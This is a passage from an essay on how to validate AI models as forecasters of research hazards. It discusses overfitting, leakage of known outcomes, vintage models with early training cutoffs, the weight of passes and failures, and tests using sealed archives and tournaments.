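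On Worrall's account, a fact can support a theory even if the theorist already knew it, as long as the theorist didn't need it to construct the theory. Similarly, a tester who knows about Hiroshima can still write a question about every heading in a 1937 index, provided nothing in the question depends on that knowledge. The threshold for harm is harder to keep independent of what the tester knows, so the tester could take it from an existing definition of disaster.

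Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A model overfits when it matches accidental features of its data and so does worse on new data. One guard is the Akaike score, which subtracts the number of adjustable parameters, k, from the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data:

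score = ln(probability of the data) − k

A higher score is better. On three yes-or-no cases, a forecaster that always says 50 percent gives the right set of answers a probability of 1/8, so it scores ln(1/8), or −2.1. A forecaster that a tester adjusted three times, until it was certain and right about all three cases, scores ln(1) − 3, or −3. By this measure, the adjusted forecaster should do worse on new cases than the one that always says 50 percent. This is only an illustration, because the formula is unreliable for such a small sample and a change to a prompt is not exactly a parameter, but it shows that a few adjustments can make a perfect result on three cases worthless.

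Someone who could fully inspect a theory would see any overfitting, and so would not need to know how its author arrived at it. Nobody can inspect a language model that way. It has billions of parameters, and training adjusted all of them to text that, for a present-day model, includes the outcomes. How the model and prompt were developed is therefore important evidence. *State of the field*, a review of the debate over prediction, quotes a philosopher who compares passing off accommodation as prediction to fabricating results. A tester who publishes only the final prompt comes close to doing this, even unintentionally.

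#### When accommodation is harmless

Deborah Mayo gives an example in which a result is made to fit known data and is still reliable. A class's average test score is calculated from the scores, so it is bound to fit them, and it is also bound to be right. Measuring a false-alarm rate on several hundred random controls is similar. But Mayo objects to a study that compared many childhood experiences with many later habits and reported the strongest links, since some links would appear by chance. Picking the best of many prompts has the same fault, because a prompt can also score well by chance.

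In Marc Lange's variation on the coin example, the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We would then trust both people's predictions for the next toss about equally, because we could see the pattern ourselves. For hazards, the pattern would be a mechanism that explains more than one case. Suppose a model explains the danger of CFCs by working out where the gas ends up and what breaks it down there. Even if its designers already knew that CFCs were dangerous, anyone can test the same reasoning on other gases, which they couldn't do if the model gave only a high probability of danger.

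An AI model that explains a past hazard well could not necessarily have predicted it. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, observes that researchers in many fields confuse these two abilities by assuming that a model that explains well must also predict well. A present-day AI model can explain the ozone hole well because chemists have already explained it.

### Would a vintage model's result carry over to a current one?

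The cleanest tests use vintage models, which nobody would choose to advise a review board. Levine and colleagues hope that studying these models will improve our understanding of AI in general. There is some reason to expect this, because vintage and current models learn in the same basic way, by predicting text. If even a small model could rank nuclear research above comparable fields using only the journals of its day, those journals must have contained enough information to support that ranking. A stronger model should be able to extract at least as much.

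A current model might still not report what it extracted. Developers train current models to be helpful, cautious and agreeable, and any of these traits could shift an estimate of danger. They also train them on decades of warnings about technology, so the models may have learned a general tendency toward alarm that a model with a 1930 cutoff lacks. Zhang and Stadie reject retraining a clean stand-in for a current model because its cutoff would have to come before every test question, making it too outdated to represent the model being tested. They have recent forecasting questions in mind, and the mismatch would be far greater for a question about 1938.

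A later cutoff, such as 2019, would help with this because the model could learn from far more text and would resemble current systems much more closely. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk that proposed building such models, Evans suggests cutoffs from Roman times to 2019 and calls 2019 the easier case. But later cutoffs also leave fewer cases for testing these stronger models, since few research hazards have both appeared and been resolved since 2019.

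A vintage model is more promising for testing a method. For example, a tester could ask the same model about the same cases, once with a single question about catastrophe and once with a separate question for each of the four claims, and see which gives better rankings. The model's weakness affects both results, so the difference between them may also hold for a stronger model even though the scores do not.

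Methods don't always carry over from one model to another, though. Asai and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning hurt one model's performance and barely affected another's. A tester could therefore repeat the comparison on several models of increasing strength, using ordinary forecasting questions for the newest ones. If the better method keeps its advantage as the models improve, it will probably also do better in the system the board uses, but if the advantage shrinks at each step, the result from the vintage model is of little use.

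A smaller open question is whether a forecaster's results on a frozen set of documents agree with its results in live use. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that researchers still need to establish this directly. Testers could do so fairly easily for everyday questions by running one system live, saving what was available to it, rerunning it later on the saved documents and comparing the scores.

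### Does failure count for more than success?

One view treats a backtest as a minimum requirement: a forecaster that misses an easy past hazard can't be trusted, but catching the hazard shows only that the forecaster isn't hopeless. Mayo's idea of a severe test supports this view. A test of a claim is severe if the claim would probably fail it were the claim false. A present-day model with no foresight would probably pass a test on fission from memory, so passing is poor evidence of foresight.

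Whether the asymmetry holds depends on how likely good and poor forecasters are to pass. The table uses invented probabilities, and its last two columns show how much a pass or a failure multiplies the odds that the forecaster is good.

| Test | Good forecaster passes | Poor forecaster passes | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case, no leakage | 95% | 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.10 |
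| Easy case, but the model lacks the background knowledge | 30% | 20% | × 1.5 | × 0.88 |
| Hard case, no leakage | 30% | 2% | × 15 | × 0.71 |
| Hard case, answer leaked | 95% | 90% | × 1.06 | × 0.50 |

An easy case might be fission with a cutoff in June 1939, when the evidence for spare neutrons was already in print. Failing it cuts the odds that the AI is a good forecaster to a tenth of what they were, while passing doesn't quite double them. A pass is more informative than a failure when the case is hard and free of leakage, such as picking CFCs from a list of a hundred industrial gases with a cutoff in 1971. Poor forecasters would rarely succeed at this, but most good ones would fail too, so a failure is only weak evidence of poor judgment. The greater weight of failures in the fission case therefore comes from using easy or leaky tests, not from backtesting in general.

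Failure also counts heavily only if the model could have passed. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that anyone inferring a model's abilities from its performance has to allow for other factors that independently affect performance, such as the gaps in a vintage model's knowledge. A tester should therefore first ask the model about the separate facts, such as whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits. The failure is serious if the model knows all these facts, understands the question and still sees no danger. If it has never heard of neutrons, the test has measured its knowledge rather than its ability to recognize hazards.

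The asymmetry is hard to use with the models available now. Current models have enough knowledge for a failure to be meaningful, but leakage makes them unlikely to fail the famous cases. Vintage models are more likely to fail, but usually for reasons unrelated to foresight.

### Is a poor test better than none?

Review boards already rely on experts whose forecasts nobody has tested, so it seems unfair to reject an AI system because it has passed only a small, imperfect test. This is the best reply to the arguments above, and the record of expert judgment strengthens it. The philosophers Bishop and Trout point to about fifty years of research in which highly experienced people often predicted less reliably than simple statistical rules. They conclude that experts making important judgments would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a formula.

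*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, *American Historical Review*, 2025) cites similar results. Social scientists were no better than a sample of ordinary Americans at predicting how depression, prejudice and political polarization would change in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In earlier forecasting tournaments, experts who explained everything with one big idea did no better than random guessing, and those who drew on many ideas did only modestly better.

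Researchers needed many past cases with known outcomes, such as patients or loan applicants, to show that statistical rules beat experts. There is no comparable set of research catastrophes. A comparison between a model and physicists also has to be fair to both. Physicists can't take the fission test because they know about Hiroshima, so a model's good score on it doesn't show that the model is better than they are. Both could take a test on questions that are still open.

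How much validation the model needs also depends on how the board uses its answers. If the model only suggests ways a project might go wrong, and specialists check each one, even a barely tested model could be worth consulting, because a bad suggestion wastes an afternoon and a good one might prevent a disaster. If the board instead skips its own review when the model gives a low probability, a mistake could be catastrophic, and three successes from the last century are far too few to justify relying on it. Publishing a score might make this misuse more likely, because a tested system sounds more trustworthy than an untested one, even if the test was weak.

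### Using questions that are still open

A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, noticed that people who think long-range forecasting is possible tend to list old forecasts that came true, while people who think it impossible tend to list ones that failed. The researcher would ideally have run many forecasting experiments forwards in time, but each would take at least ten years to give results.

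Tournaments do this for shorter periods. Organizers fix the questions, collect probabilities from many people and score everyone once the outcomes are known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a large one on world politics. The winning team beat the simple average of the crowd's forecasts, partly by training its members to avoid common biases. Tournaments can therefore identify better forecasters and better methods, at least for events a year or so away.

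A hazard tournament could use frozen questions, like Mao's in astronomy, about the early steps towards a harm, such as whether a laboratory will demonstrate a particular effect within three years. But the models that answered the questions would be out of date by the time they resolved, so here too the lasting result would be about the method.

Sealed archives offer a way to avoid the wait. Gill and colleagues propose that historians predict what unopened documents will show and then check. They call this retrodiction, using the word more broadly than for outcomes that are already known. Their article proposes methods and reports no test results. It describes four ways to proceed:

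- Historians end an article with specific predictions about evidence that has not yet emerged, and state how confident they are. Two political scientists did this in 2000 for Soviet decisions at the end of the Cold War.
- They publish their predictions before visiting an archive.
- They look for predictions that other scholars made in print, often without noticing, and compare them with documents released later. For example, one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively ceased to be an issue in 1940, but later archival discoveries showed that they caused friction for decades.
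- Organizers run a tournament with recently released documents. They describe the background to historians who have not seen the documents and ask them to predict the contents.

Gill and colleagues prefer tournaments for drawing general conclusions, because the other methods produce only a few cases at a time. They answer the objection that history is too irregular to predict by saying that nobody will know until someone tests it. That is a reasonable argument for running the test, but it gives no grounds for expecting success. Penn State's *Predicting the Past* describes a pilot project to test up to 300 such predictions about human rights, sovereign debt and nuclear proliferation, but gives no results.

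A version for hazards could use files from weapons programmes, chemical companies or laboratory safety offices that outsiders have not read. The tester might ask whether a company's scientists had found that a chemical was harmful before the public knew, or how many accidental infections a laboratory recorded in a given decade. The answers already exist, so scoring could take only days. A model could not have learned them from the files, although it might have picked up hints from memoirs or court cases. Whoever writes the questions should not have read the files either.

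These tests still would not show that a forecaster can foresee a new hazard. A model predicting the contents of a file from 1955 can use what people have learned since, including which chemicals turned out to be harmful. The test therefore measures how well the model infers hidden facts about a past it knows well.

Unpublished experiments would come closer than past discoveries to testing a model on unprecedented science. Regulators and companies hold confidential results from safety tests on new substances, and a model could predict each result before seeing it. That might provide thousands of independent cases, including many harmless substances as controls. Nearly all would involve ordinary kinds of toxicity, so they would be weak evidence of how well a model would judge a hazard as unfamiliar as fission was in 1938.
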